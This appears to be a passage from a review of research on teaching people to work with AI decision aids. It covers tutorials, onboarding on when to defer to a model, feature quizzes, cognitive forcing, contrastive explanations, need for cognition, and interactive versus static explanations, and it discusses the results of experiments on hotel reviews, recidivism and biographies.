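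The choice of examples may still matter. Each person judged only 20 reviews, and a rough calculation suggests that two groups had to differ by about five percentage points for the difference to be significant. The experiment could therefore have missed a smaller benefit from careful selection. But training had little effect overall. The type of training, including none, accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy between participants, while the level of real-time assistance in the second experiment accounted for 23%.

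Participants rated the tutorials more highly than these results justify. Of the 400 who had one, 73.8% said it was helpful, including 90% of those with the combined tutorial. People with random examples were significantly less likely to call their tutorial helpful than people with guidelines or the combined tutorial, even though random examples had the clearest effect on accuracy. A designer who chose a tutorial by asking users would probably have picked the combined one, although there was no evidence that it taught them more.

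### Memorising "Chicago"

Lai and colleagues ran a smaller study before the experiments to improve the tutorials, and its results suggest why people learned so little. Sixteen engineering graduate students, most of them computer scientists, went through one of four tutorials and then judged 20 reviews while thinking aloud. Four students had the guidelines, eight had examples chosen by one of the two methods, and four had both.

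All eight students given guidelines remembered a couple of the rules and applied them. Of the 12 who had seen examples, seven relied only on memorised words or on matching patterns. One of them recited "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." All 12 were confused about why the highlighted words pointed to a genuine or a fake review, and they made up their own reasons to help them remember the words. A few worked out something close to the guidelines without seeing them. One student called a review fake after remarking that it "didn't have anything specific to offer". Another started judging reviews by their length.

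Each tutorial had four students, so the counts are too small to compare the tutorials. Participants in the large experiments also expressed confusion, in comments such as "I could not understand why words were chosen for the reason."

Memorising a word helps only as long as the pattern behind it holds. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" could be a specific point of comparison, the kind of detail that real guests mention. A person who has learned only that "Chicago" is a red word will make the same mistake as the model, while someone who knows why the word usually points to a fake review has a chance of correcting it. The experiments could not measure this advantage, because the test reviews were about the same Chicago hotels as the training reviews.

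Students also had trouble remembering the guidelines. They said there were too many and asked to see them while deciding. Being able to do so made no significant difference in the second experiment, but the people who had that option could also see the predicted label.

Lai and colleagues concluded that tutorials need to help people work out why a feature matters. They suggested asking learners to propose theories and test them on the model, for instance by adding or removing words in a review. The feature quiz that Liu and colleagues later used is a simpler way to make people think about the highlights. Lai and colleagues also acknowledged that detecting deception may be too hard to teach in a short tutorial.

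### Why the simpler model taught people more

BERT detected fake reviews with 90.9% accuracy, better than the linear model. Experiment 3 tested whether people also learned more from BERT. Half of the 480 participants worked through ten spaced-repetition examples, and the other half had no training. Everyone then judged 20 reviews with highlights but no predicted label. The highlights came from the linear model, from BERT's attention values (unsigned) or from LIME applied to BERT. Each trained group's examples were based on the same source as its highlights.

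Training improved accuracy with all three kinds of highlights. People did best with the linear model's highlights, worse with LIME and worst with attention, and all of these differences were significant (p < 0.001). Accuracy after training was still only about 70%. The source of the highlights accounted for 13% of the variation between participants and training for 5%, so the source mattered more than the training. The linear model's tutorial was also the most popular, and 85% of the people who had it called it useful.

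One likely reason is that a linear model gives a word the same weight wherever it occurs, so what people learn about "Chicago" from one review applies to the next. LIME fits a new approximation to each prediction, so the same word can change shade or even colour from one review to another. Lai and colleagues cite their earlier finding that explanations of deep learning models were less consistent than those of linear models. Another likely reason, which the experiment can't separate from the first, is that signed highlights from a linear model nearly reveal its answer.

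It is also unclear what the training taught. Because the highlights stayed on the screen in the prediction phase, participants may have learned to read the colours but not much about hotel reviews. Experiment 1 gives some support for this, since spaced-repetition examples alone did not significantly help people who then judged reviews without highlights. But Experiment 3 could detect smaller effects than Experiment 1, because it compared 240 trained people with 240 untrained ones.

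None of these tutorials prepared people for the model's errors. Lai and colleagues see this as another reason for the limited improvement and recommend that tutorials cover a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Tutorial examples taken from the model's training data will make it look more reliable than it is, because a model usually performs better on that data than on new cases.

### Teaching people when to rely on the AI

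Training people on an AI's strengths and weaknesses is often called onboarding. It is less demanding than learning the model's patterns, because people only need to know which cases the AI is likely to handle better than they would.

The simplest form of onboarding is to state the AI's accuracy. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, argue for using examples instead. They cite an experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues, in which stating a model's accuracy affected people's trust at first, but the effect faded quickly once they saw the model at work. They also cite a study by Arjun Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in which people taught with seven hand-picked examples became better at detecting the failures of an AI that answered questions about images.

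To choose such examples automatically, Mozannar and colleagues needed a model of how people learn. They assumed that a person starts with a habit, such as handing a case to the AI whenever it looks hard. After training, if a new case is similar enough to one of the examples, the person follows that example's lesson instead of the habit. Each example has a radius that determines how similar a case has to be for its lesson to apply.

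The algorithm first works out whether the person should use the AI for each case in a dataset, which they should if the AI's expected error is no larger than their own. It then adds examples greedily, each time picking the example and radius that would most reduce the errors the person and AI make together. SP-LIME picks examples by their features, regardless of what the learner already knows, whereas this algorithm treats an example as useful only if it would change what the person does. For instance, a football question would not be useful if people already correctly ignore the AI on football questions.

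Choosing good training examples requires knowing where people go wrong. In one set of simulations, learners who had seen 30 well-chosen examples were 6.4 percentage points less accurate than a perfect rule for choosing between person and AI, compared with 16.7 points for learners without training. Most of this benefit disappeared, leaving a gap of 13.5 points, when the algorithm that chose the examples had no information about the learners' own errors.

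### Could people find the pattern themselves?

The experiment with real people used questions about passages from Wikipedia. Mozannar and colleagues first examined a leading model for this task but found only a few small areas where it tended to fail, so they built a simulated AI instead. It was always right on some of 11 topics, such as films or soccer, and always wrong on the others.

Participants in the main group studied nine examples, each from a different topic. They answered each question or let the AI answer it, and then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two contrasting examples and a list of typical words for the topic, and wrote a lesson in their own words. A second group wrote lessons too, but LIME selected their examples, and they did not see the contrasting examples or the list of words. In the prediction phase, both groups had their lessons on the screen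 and could answer each of 15 questions themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. A third group received no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding.

Each group had 50 people. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The AI alone scored 46.7 because the researchers picked seven questions it got right and eight it got wrong.

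| | Main group | LIME examples | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people handed to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| People who found the right lessons | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | – |

Teaching people did about as much for their overall performance as showing them the AI's answer. The main group did significantly better than the other two groups on the questions they answered themselves. But when they handed over a question, the AI was wrong more often than it was for the untaught group. This comparison puts the teaching at a slight disadvantage, because people who can see the AI's answer may hand over a question just to save typing when they agree with it.

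Half of the main group worked out that the AI was good at some topics and bad at others. Of the rest, 14 found a pattern that was the wrong kind, too broad, or too narrow, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. People who found the right pattern scored 62.8 overall, and the others scored 53.5. Finding the pattern may not have caused all of that difference, because people who read carefully enough to spot it probably also answer questions more carefully.

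Half the participants missed the pattern in the simulated AI's errors, even though it failed on whole topics, which is about as easy a pattern to learn as an AI could have. A real system's errors follow less clear patterns. The researchers first examined a model with so few clear areas of weakness that they didn't think it suitable for the experiment, and this difficulty is likely to grow as models improve.

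### Giving people the pattern in words

The obvious remedy is to tell people the lesson. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automated this with a language model. The system uses records of how people perform with and without the AI to find groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little.

A language model then writes a first description of each group, using short captions of 15 cases inside the group and five outside it. The system searches for cases outside the group that resemble the description and cases inside it that don't, and the language model revises its text. In one example, the first version described a highway at night in various kinds of weather. The system found a city street full of cars at night, which resembled the description but wasn't in the group. The final version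 specified an uncongested highway.

Onboarding began with a few practice cases and a card of basic facts about the AI. In each lesson that followed, participants decided a case while seeing the AI's output, then found out whether they and the AI had been right. Next, they read the description of the group, with advice on whether to use or ignore the AI for such cases, and could look through more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

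One task was to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. According to the card for this task, the AI was correct on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four. The other task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, provided the answers and one-sentence explanations. Some participants saw the advice on the screen during the prediction phase, either after the lessons or instead of them.

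| | Road images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, advice on screen only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the road images, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correcting for multiple comparisons). People who had taken them achieved complementary performance on average, although the study compared their accuracy statistically only with that of people who had the AI but no lessons. They also took about six seconds per image instead of eight.

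It is less certain that the descriptions caused the gain. Another group practised with feedback on examples chosen by an older method, but got no descriptions. They reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that practice alone doesn't explain the gain. But the two kinds of training differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 50 people in each group.

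On the exam questions, the lessons had no effect, for which Mozannar and colleagues give two reasons. The AI was 20 points more accurate than people, and GPT-3.5's explanations often included a statement that the question lacked the information needed to answer it, so people already had reason to doubt the answer. When the accuracy gap is that wide, relying on the AI is usually the right choice, and a lesson about when not to can't add much. On the road images, people and the AI were about equally good, so people had more to gain from knowing which to trust on a particular image.

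People who saw only the advice on the screen were about five points less accurate on the exam questions and took six seconds longer per question, though the drop in accuracy was not significant after correction (p = 0.10). Adding the advice to the lessons did not improve on the lessons alone in either task.

### General lessons and changing conditions

This kind of onboarding has to be built for one model and one task. Teaching people about machine learning in general takes less work. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied how such teaching changes non-experts' reliance on models. The literature review in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) concludes that carefully designed training before use can reduce inappropriate reliance, but that literacy lessons have worked only for people with certain characteristics.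 An average over all participants could therefore hide a benefit for some.

Lessons about a model can also stop holding when it is used on new kinds of cases. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), which studies debugging an AI system as a way of learning when to rely on it, notes that systems in real use often have to advise on out-of-distribution cases. A driver who has learned that the AI does well on quiet highways at night in one country may find that this isn't true in another. Mozannar and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in 2021. On the two of the 11 topics that were missing from the teaching examples, the taught group scored 70.9 and the untaught group 72.9, although there were too few such questions for a reliable comparison.

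### Recent work on language models

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) starts from the failure on exam questions and examines why onboarding hasn't worked for language models. The study taught people descriptions of the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, then measured how well they could anticipate its errors. Earlier work had measured the combined accuracy of the person and the AI.

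How well people anticipate errors is a more direct test of whether they have learned the lesson than joint accuracy, which also depends on how good they are at the task. Someone who correctly suspects an error in a chemistry answer may not know the right answer. People became better at anticipating errors in ten subjects of the MMLU collection and worse in four. The study suggests that some descriptions of failures are harder to apply to a particular question than others.

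The count of subjects is weak evidence by itself. If teaching had no effect and each subject were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as ten to four would occur about 18% of the time. Anticipating errors also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the 2021 experiment, even participants who had written down the right lessons and had them on the screen often delegated questions to the AI on topics it always got wrong.

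## Do feature quizzes and other prompts to think improve learning from explanations?

Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether their feature quiz helped, because everyone who trained with AI help took it. Studies of related prompts have had mixed results. Making people stop and think can reduce overreliance on the AI, but it doesn't necessarily teach them anything they can use later without it. People have learned more when they needed the explanation to work out the answer, or when it addressed a mistake they were likely to make.

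### How the feature quiz works

Liu and colleagues added the quiz to make sure that participants understood the highlights. Each training example followed the same steps:

1. The participant reads the case and guesses the answer.
2. The screen shows the correct answer, the model's prediction and the signed highlights.
3. The quiz appears below. It asks for one positive feature and one negative feature, and offers two candidates for each.
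4. The submit button stays inactive for five seconds, to discourage random answers.
5. The participant can go on to the next example only after getting both features right.

The software picks each correct candidate at random from the features on the screen. It picks each wrong candidate from features that don't push the prediction in the direction asked about. For the invented defendant, the candidates for the positive feature might be "earlier failure to appear" and "age", and those for the negative feature "age" and "number of prior arrests".

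A person who guesses has a one in two chance of getting each question right, and a one in four chance of passing on any attempt. Someone who keeps track of the combinations that failed needs at most four attempts, and 2.5 on average. The five-second delay starts when the quiz appears, so it does little to slow repeated guessing. But the chance of passing the quizzes for all six defendants on the first attempt by guessing is only 1 in 4,096, so the number of attempts would be a good way to identify people who guess.

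### Reading the colours

The quiz tests whether people can read the highlights. In one example, the model had classified a biography as a teacher's. The text above the quiz listed the pink words that favoured this prediction, including "teacher", "school" and "she", and the blue words that counted against it, including "and", "I" and "mixed". The correct answers were "she" and "mixed", which participants could copy from the list.

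They didn't need to know why "mixed" should count against being a teacher, and there may be no good reason. Yet this kind of question confused the students in Lai and colleagues' tutorials. The quiz also doesn't test how much a feature matters. The software chooses features at random, so it is as likely to ask about "and" as about "school", and a person can pass without learning that one carries far more weight than the other.

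Checking that people can read the colours is still worthwhile. A participant who mixes up pink and blue will learn the opposite of what the model does, and many people hardly look at explanations unless they have to.

A drawback of the quiz is that some correct answers were demographic features. In one example about a defendant, the positive feature was a prior failure to appear and the negative feature was "Race Black". A failure to appear counts towards "will violate", so being Black must have counted towards "will not violate" in this model. In the biography example, participants had to confirm that the word "she" counted towards "teacher". Liu and colleagues included race and gender to see how people would use them, and they state that a model in real use should not contain them. But participants had to select the demographic feature to finish such an example, which may have made the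 association easier to remember. The questions covered only how the AI used the features, not whether the associations were fair or true, but participants then had to decide new cases with whatever they had learned.

### Why the effect of the quiz is unknown

The 2021 experiment had six conditions, five of which included AI help during training. All five had the quiz. The remaining condition differed from them in several other ways:

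| | Training with AI help | Training without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 6 defendants or 5 biographies | 2 |
| Choice of examples | Selected by SP-LIME | First two |
| Predicted label and explanation | Yes | No |
| Feature quiz | Yes | No |

Any difference between the two columns could come from the quiz, the extra examples, how the researchers chose those examples, the explanations, or some combination. No two conditions differed significantly in accuracy on either set of defendants, so even the full training produced no detectable gain. The quiz is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit for this kind of decision, unless another part of the training reduced accuracy.

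To isolate the quiz's effect, researchers would randomly assign people to the same training with or without it. Because the quiz also keeps people on the page, a third group should wait five seconds without a question. A fourth group could get a harder question, such as why a feature might matter or what the model would predict for a slightly different defendant. Everyone would then decide some new cases without AI, to show what they had learned, and others with the predicted label shown. Scoring their decisions separately for correct and wrong predictions would show whether the quiz affected overreliance.

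The experiment would need to be large. The 2021 study had 216 people in each condition. By a rough calculation, comparing two groups of that size would probably miss a difference of less than three percentage points. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 1,900 people per group.

### Making people stop and think

Other researchers have tested prompts during the prediction phase. A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick, habitual decision and makes the person think about it, as checklists and diagnostic time-outs do for doctors. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three of these with AI advice. In one, people had to click a button to see the advice. In another, they gave their own answer first and could then revise it. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds and were told on screen that the AI was processing the image.

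The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another one. The researchers compared the three interruptions with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. One of these two designs also stated the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure.

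| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice, although people given it still did much worse than people without AI. The three interruptions (waiting, clicking and answering first) did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show which works best.

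Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also seem to have rejected more good advice. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the scored questions, the figures imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with cognitive forcing. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had behaved the same way, cognitive forcing would have raised accuracy by about seven percentage points. An interruption that makes people more sceptical is more useful when the AI makes many errors.

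Participants rated the systems with cognitive forcing as more complex. On average they did not trust or like them significantly less, but people who trusted or liked their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that designers have to trade off a system's popularity against how well it protects people from the AI's errors.

### Learning from advice

Cognitive forcing may help people resist bad advice without teaching them anything. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured learning directly. Participants chose which of two meals had more of a given nutrient. They answered three questions on each of eight facts about food, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. The first question measured what they already knew, the second came with or without AI help, and the third tested what they had learned.

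The learning score is the improvement in accuracy from the first to the last question, as a share of the improvement possible. Someone who goes from 50% to 75% scores 0.5, because they have closed half the gap to 100%. If accuracy falls, the score is negative, and its size is the fall as a share of the starting accuracy.

Three experiments each compared one form of AI help with two kinds of feedback given without AI. The first kind showed only whether an answer was right, and the second added the relevant fact in the same words as the AI's explanation.

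| AI help | Learning with AI help | Learning with right-or-wrong feedback | Learning with feedback and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation (268 people) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without recommendation (221 people) | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms of AI help improved decisions while the help was available. But when the AI recommended an answer and showed a useful fact, people learned no more than they did from being told whether they were right. When it showed the fact without a recommendation, they learned as much as they did from feedback with an explanation. The pattern was the same in a replication with new participants.

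Gajos and Mamykina think the recommendation made it unnecessary to process the explanation. A person who reads only that milk contains a lot of carbohydrates still has to work out which meal contains milk and what follows from that. Gajos and Mamykina got the idea from research on navigation aids, which found that people learned more about a route from a map that showed their position than from one that also told them where to turn.

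The result for people who answered first is more surprising, because this kind of cognitive forcing had reduced overreliance on the AI in the carbohydrate task. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may lead people to reflect on what they already know and trust their own judgement more, but not to combine it with the AI's information. If so, a prompt can protect people against errors without making them better at the task later.

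The comparison between the forms of AI help is indirect, because each had its own experiment. The design without a recommendation also used green arrows to point at the explanation, while the other designs pointed them at the recommended answer, so people using it may have noticed the explanation more. The AI was always right, so the experiments didn't test how people would cope with a false statement about avocados, for example, which they could learn just as well as a true one.

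The feature quiz asks people to report what the explanation shows, whereas Gajos and Mamykina made people use the explanation. A closer equivalent in the defendant task would hide the predicted label and let people infer it from the highlights. They might still learn little about defendants, since they could infer the label by comparing the amounts of pink and blue. Also, the facts about food in Gajos and Mamykina's study were true regardless of any model, while the weight a classifier gives a word may not reflect anything people can use elsewhere.

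### Explanations aimed at likely mistakes

A designer can change what the explanation covers instead of withholding the recommendation. Miller's review argued that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) applied this idea in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their system predicts the answer a layperson would probably give, then explains why the AI recommends something else.

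The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates: its intensity, its effect on muscles and flexibility, and the option of doing it indoors in a group. The contrastive explanation states that many people would choose resistance training and that it may be better for building muscle, then focuses on flexibility, where pilates is better.

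The system finds the relevant differences by scoring both exercises on the same criteria, with weights learned from an expert's choices, and subtracting one set of scores from the other. With invented scores, it might look like this:

| | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muscle building | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Indoors, in a group | 2 | 2 | 0 |

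The explanation leaves out rows where the difference is zero. A second set of weights, learned from crowd workers' choices, predicts which exercise people are likely to pick. GPT-4 turned the results into prose.

The study kept 628 participants for analysis. They chose exercises for five people without AI, then for 14 with one of the designs below, then for five more without AI. The simulated AI was right 71.4% of the time, compared with about 30% for people on their own in earlier tests. The accuracy figures are for the final five questions, adjusted for how well people did on the first five:

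| Help with the 14 middle questions | Accuracy afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, given first | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with the predicted answer than from the ordinary explanation (p = 0.02), and their decisions with AI help were no less accurate. They could see the recommendation throughout, so hiding it isn't the only way to help people learn. The gain was eight percentage points, or 0.4 more correct answers out of five, and Buçinca and colleagues tested people only immediately afterwards.

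The benefit seems to come from predicting the person's mistake, because contrasting the AI's choice with a random exercise was barely better than an ordinary explanation. However, the difference between the random and predicted contrasts was only marginally significant. Contrasting the AI's choice with the person's actual answer should in theory have worked best, because it required no prediction, but it was not significantly better than the ordinary explanation. People who had to answer first also felt less competent and less free in their choices than people who saw the predicted contrast. A prompt that requires an extra step can therefore be less pleasant without teaching people more.

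Comparisons between AI help and no AI are less reliable than those between explanations. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time, but only from the groups with AI help. Removing these weak participants would make any AI help look better. The comparison between ordinary and contrastive explanations avoids this problem because the same rule applied to both groups.

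AI can also give feedback on a finished answer instead of advice on an open question. Förster, Broder and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, designed a randomized experiment to test whether explanations help people learn from such feedback. They propose that explanations make feedback more informative and improve people's performance, which leads to more learning. They expect these effects to depend on what a person already knows. Prior knowledge would matter for the other prompts too, because people can't learn something they already know, such as that avocados are fatty, however carefully they read the explanation.

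### Who benefits from having to think?

Prompts to think may work better for people who like thinking. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition, and measure it by asking people how much they enjoy mental effort. Researchers usually split participants into high and low groups near the middle of the scale.

Gajos and Mamykina found that when people saw explanations but no recommendation, those high in need for cognition had a learning score of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for those low in it (p = 0.02). The two groups did not differ significantly when they got feedback without AI. The explanation-only design, from which people learned the most, therefore also widened the gap between the two groups, although the low group still learned something.

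Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mostly helped people high in need for cognition, but their results don't firmly support this. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group, and both increases were significant. On the full task, which also required the best replacement, the high group improved from 2% to 11%, while the low group's increase from 3% to 6% was not significant. However, the standard errors are large enough that the difference between these two gains could be due to chance.

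With the ordinary designs, people who enjoy mental effort more (the high group) accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for those who enjoy it less (the low group). The low group made more mistakes of its own, so it was no better at finding the right ingredient. The high group trusted and liked the systems with cognitive forcing less than the ordinary ones, while the low group had no clear preference.

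Other studies have found no difference, or a difference in the opposite direction. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on loan applications with various kinds of AI help, and need for cognition made no significant difference to their accuracy or mental effort. The paper also describes conflicting results from earlier work on music recommendation. In one study, where people had to open the explanations themselves, explanations made people low in need for cognition more confident about their playlists and people high in it less confident. A follow-up that always displayed the explanations found no such effect. The trait may therefore matter mainly when people have to make an effort to get or use an explanation, which would also fit the results of Gajos and Mamykina.

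Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, found that explaining the individual prediction reduced overreliance among people low in need for cognition, from about 28% to 11%, but increased it among people high in it, from 17% to about 24%. The analysis covered cases where the AI was wrong and stated low confidence, and combined part of the loan data with a study of job applications, for a total of 242 people. Other participants saw a summary of rules or of the model's general behaviour instead. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may use the details of an individual explanation to convince themselves that the AI is right.

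This finding rests on 133 decisions and is only just significant (p = 0.041). The percentages also differ greatly from those implied by the study's own statistical model, though the direction is the same. In the model, overreliance on the AI for job applications fell from about 81% to 62% in the low group and rose from about 67% to 80% in the high group. Cau and Spano propose adapting explanations to each user's need for cognition, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter prompts for people who score low on it. The results are so inconsistent that a designer would have little reason to expect either policy to work.

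## Do interactive explanations lead to better decisions than static ones?

The most direct comparisons found that interactive explanations did not improve decisions over static ones. In the largest experiment, Liu and colleagues had people predict what defendants would do or what job someone held. People who could edit a case and watch the AI's prediction change were no more accurate than people who saw a fixed display, and they did not accept significantly fewer wrong predictions. A smaller 2024 experiment with bird photographs had similar results. Neither study was precise enough to rule out a benefit of a few percentage points.

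### Three tasks and two kinds of display

Liu and colleagues used three datasets. ICPSR, from the US Department of Justice, covers 40,551 defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009, and the task is to predict whether a defendant will violate pretrial release terms. COMPAS, which shares its name with the commercial risk tool, covers 7,214 defendants, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. BIOS contains 205,360 online biographies of physicians, surgeons, psychologists, teachers and professors, and the task is to identify the person's profession. The researchers chose these five professions from 29 because a classifier often confused them with each other.

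Linear classifiers made all the predictions. The static display showed the predicted label and signed highlights in shades of pink and blue. It coloured all seven facts in a defendant's profile and the ten most important words in a biography, but did not show the weights as numbers.

The interactive display kept all of this and added sliders, menus and deletable words for what-if editing. The edited profile appeared next to the defendant's real one. In the biography task, people could restore a deleted word or choose how many words to highlight. Both versions also listed the features with their weights, and people could search this list in the biography task.

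The interactive display differed from the static one in several ways, so if it had improved decisions, the cause could have been the editing, the adjustable highlights or the numbers.

### Six conditions

For each task, Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned them at random to six conditions, with 216 people in each. Nobody could take part twice, so the three tasks together had 3,888 participants. The name of each condition gives the help in the training phase first and the help in the prediction phase second:

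| Condition | Training phase | Prediction phase |
|---|---|---|
| None/None | Two examples without AI help | No AI help |
| Static/None | Label and static explanation | No AI help |
| Static/Static | Label and static explanation | Label and static explanation |
| Interactive/None | Label and interactive explanation | No AI help |
| Interactive/Static | Label and interactive explanation | Label and static explanation |
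| Interactive/Interactive | Label and interactive explanation | Label and interactive explanation |

Two pairs of conditions isolate the effect of interactivity in training. Within each pair, the conditions differ only in whether the training was interactive or static. After training, people in Interactive/None and Static/None made decisions without AI, while people in Interactive/Static and Static/Static had static help.

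Only the comparison between Interactive/Interactive and Interactive/Static isolates the effect of interactivity in real-time assistance. Its result applies to people who have already practised with the controls. There was no Static/Interactive condition because the researchers did not want participants to face an unfamiliar interface in the prediction phase. Interactive/Interactive and Static/Static differ in both phases, so comparing them tests the combined effect.

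No group saw only the label or only the highlights. The experiment can therefore compare static with interactive help, but it can't show what either kind of explanation adds to the label.

### Accuracy, overreliance and time

Interactivity did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, in either phase. In the two recidivism tasks, none of the six groups differed significantly from any other, including the people who had no AI help. Liu and colleagues analysed in-distribution and out-of-distribution cases separately, and the p-values for any difference between the groups were 0.43 and 0.18 respectively for ICPSR, and 0.27 and 0.43 for COMPAS.

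On in-distribution biographies, each of the three groups with real-time assistance was more accurate than each of the three groups without it (p < 0.001). Nearly all of these differences were also significant on out-of-distribution biographies. But accuracy did not differ significantly between static and interactive assistance, and the AI's predicted label alone might have been enough to produce these gains.

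One reason why the label did so little for accuracy with defendants is arithmetical. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a person agrees with the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong. If p is the AI's accuracy and a is the rate of agreement, then

person's accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

Raising the rate of agreement by ten percentage points then raises the person's accuracy by 10 × (2p − 1) points, where p is the model's accuracy. The gain is 7.4 points with a model that is right about 87% of the time, as in the hotel-review experiments. With the ICPSR model, it is 3.7 points for in-distribution defendants (68.4% model accuracy) and only one point for the others (55.0%). People can therefore agree with a weak model much more often without becoming noticeably more accurate.

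The results for overreliance fit this explanation. In all three tasks, people generally agreed with more of the AI's wrong predictions when they could see those predictions. For groups without real-time assistance, agreement means that a person happened to choose the same answer as the AI. Interactive explanations did not reduce overreliance compared with static ones, although Liu and colleagues had expected people to use the controls to find faults in the AI's reasoning.

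In ICPSR, overreliance was highest in the Interactive/Interactive condition for both in-distribution and out-of-distribution defendants, though not significantly higher than in Static/Static. People in this condition agreed with wrong predictions significantly more often than with correct ones for in-distribution defendants (p < 0.05). The other groups tended to do the same, so interactivity may not be the cause.

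Participants also took longer in the interactive conditions, without making measurably better decisions. The median time was about 12 minutes in those conditions and 7 minutes in the others. Interactivity may not account for all of the difference, because the faster conditions include None/None, which had only two training examples and no feature quiz.

On out-of-distribution ICPSR defendants, Interactive/None, which offered the interactive controls only in training, had the highest accuracy gain of the six conditions. Interactive/Interactive, which also offered them during decisions, had a slightly negative one. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 across the groups), so they are weak evidence that the controls help in training but do harm during decisions. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that interactive real-time assistance hurt performance.

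### Cases unlike the training data

The experiment also tested whether people help more when cases differ from the AI's training data. Researchers usually split a dataset at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Liu and colleagues argue that this overstates how well the AI will perform in real use, where some cases will be unlike those it was trained on. They expected people to handle such cases better than the AI and to notice when a pattern no longer applied.

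To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers trained each model on only part of the range of one feature. The ICPSR model learned from defendants aged 25 or over, the COMPAS model from defendants aged 26 or over, and the BIOS model from biographies of at least 281 characters. In the prediction phase, each participant judged ten cases from the range used in training and ten from the excluded range (younger defendants or shorter biographies).

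The researchers chose the splits to maximize the drop in the AI's accuracy. They also drew test cases with five random seeds and kept the draw with the largest drop. These choices make it easier to see whether people respond to a change in the AI's reliability, but they exaggerate how much a shift in the data would normally reduce its accuracy.

These are the results for people without AI help and for the AI on the same cases:

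| Task and type of case | People | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR, in-distribution | 60.9% | 68.4% | −7.5 |
| ICPSR, out-of-distribution | 55.9% | 55.0% | +0.9 |
| COMPAS, in-distribution | 60.0% | 65.5% | −5.5 |
| COMPAS, out-of-distribution | 54.5% | 56.1% | −1.6 |
| BIOS, in-distribution | 63.5% | 84.1% | −20.6 |
| BIOS, out-of-distribution | 68.4% | 76.6% | −8.2 |

People's accuracy came closer to the AI's on the unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, but in the recidivism tasks this happened only because the AI's accuracy fell further than theirs. In BIOS, people improved by 4.9 percentage points, but the AI's drop of 7.5 points accounts for most of the change. Narrowing the gap this way would not be an improvement for a court, since decisions about younger defendants would be less accurate than decisions about older ones, whether people or the AI made them.

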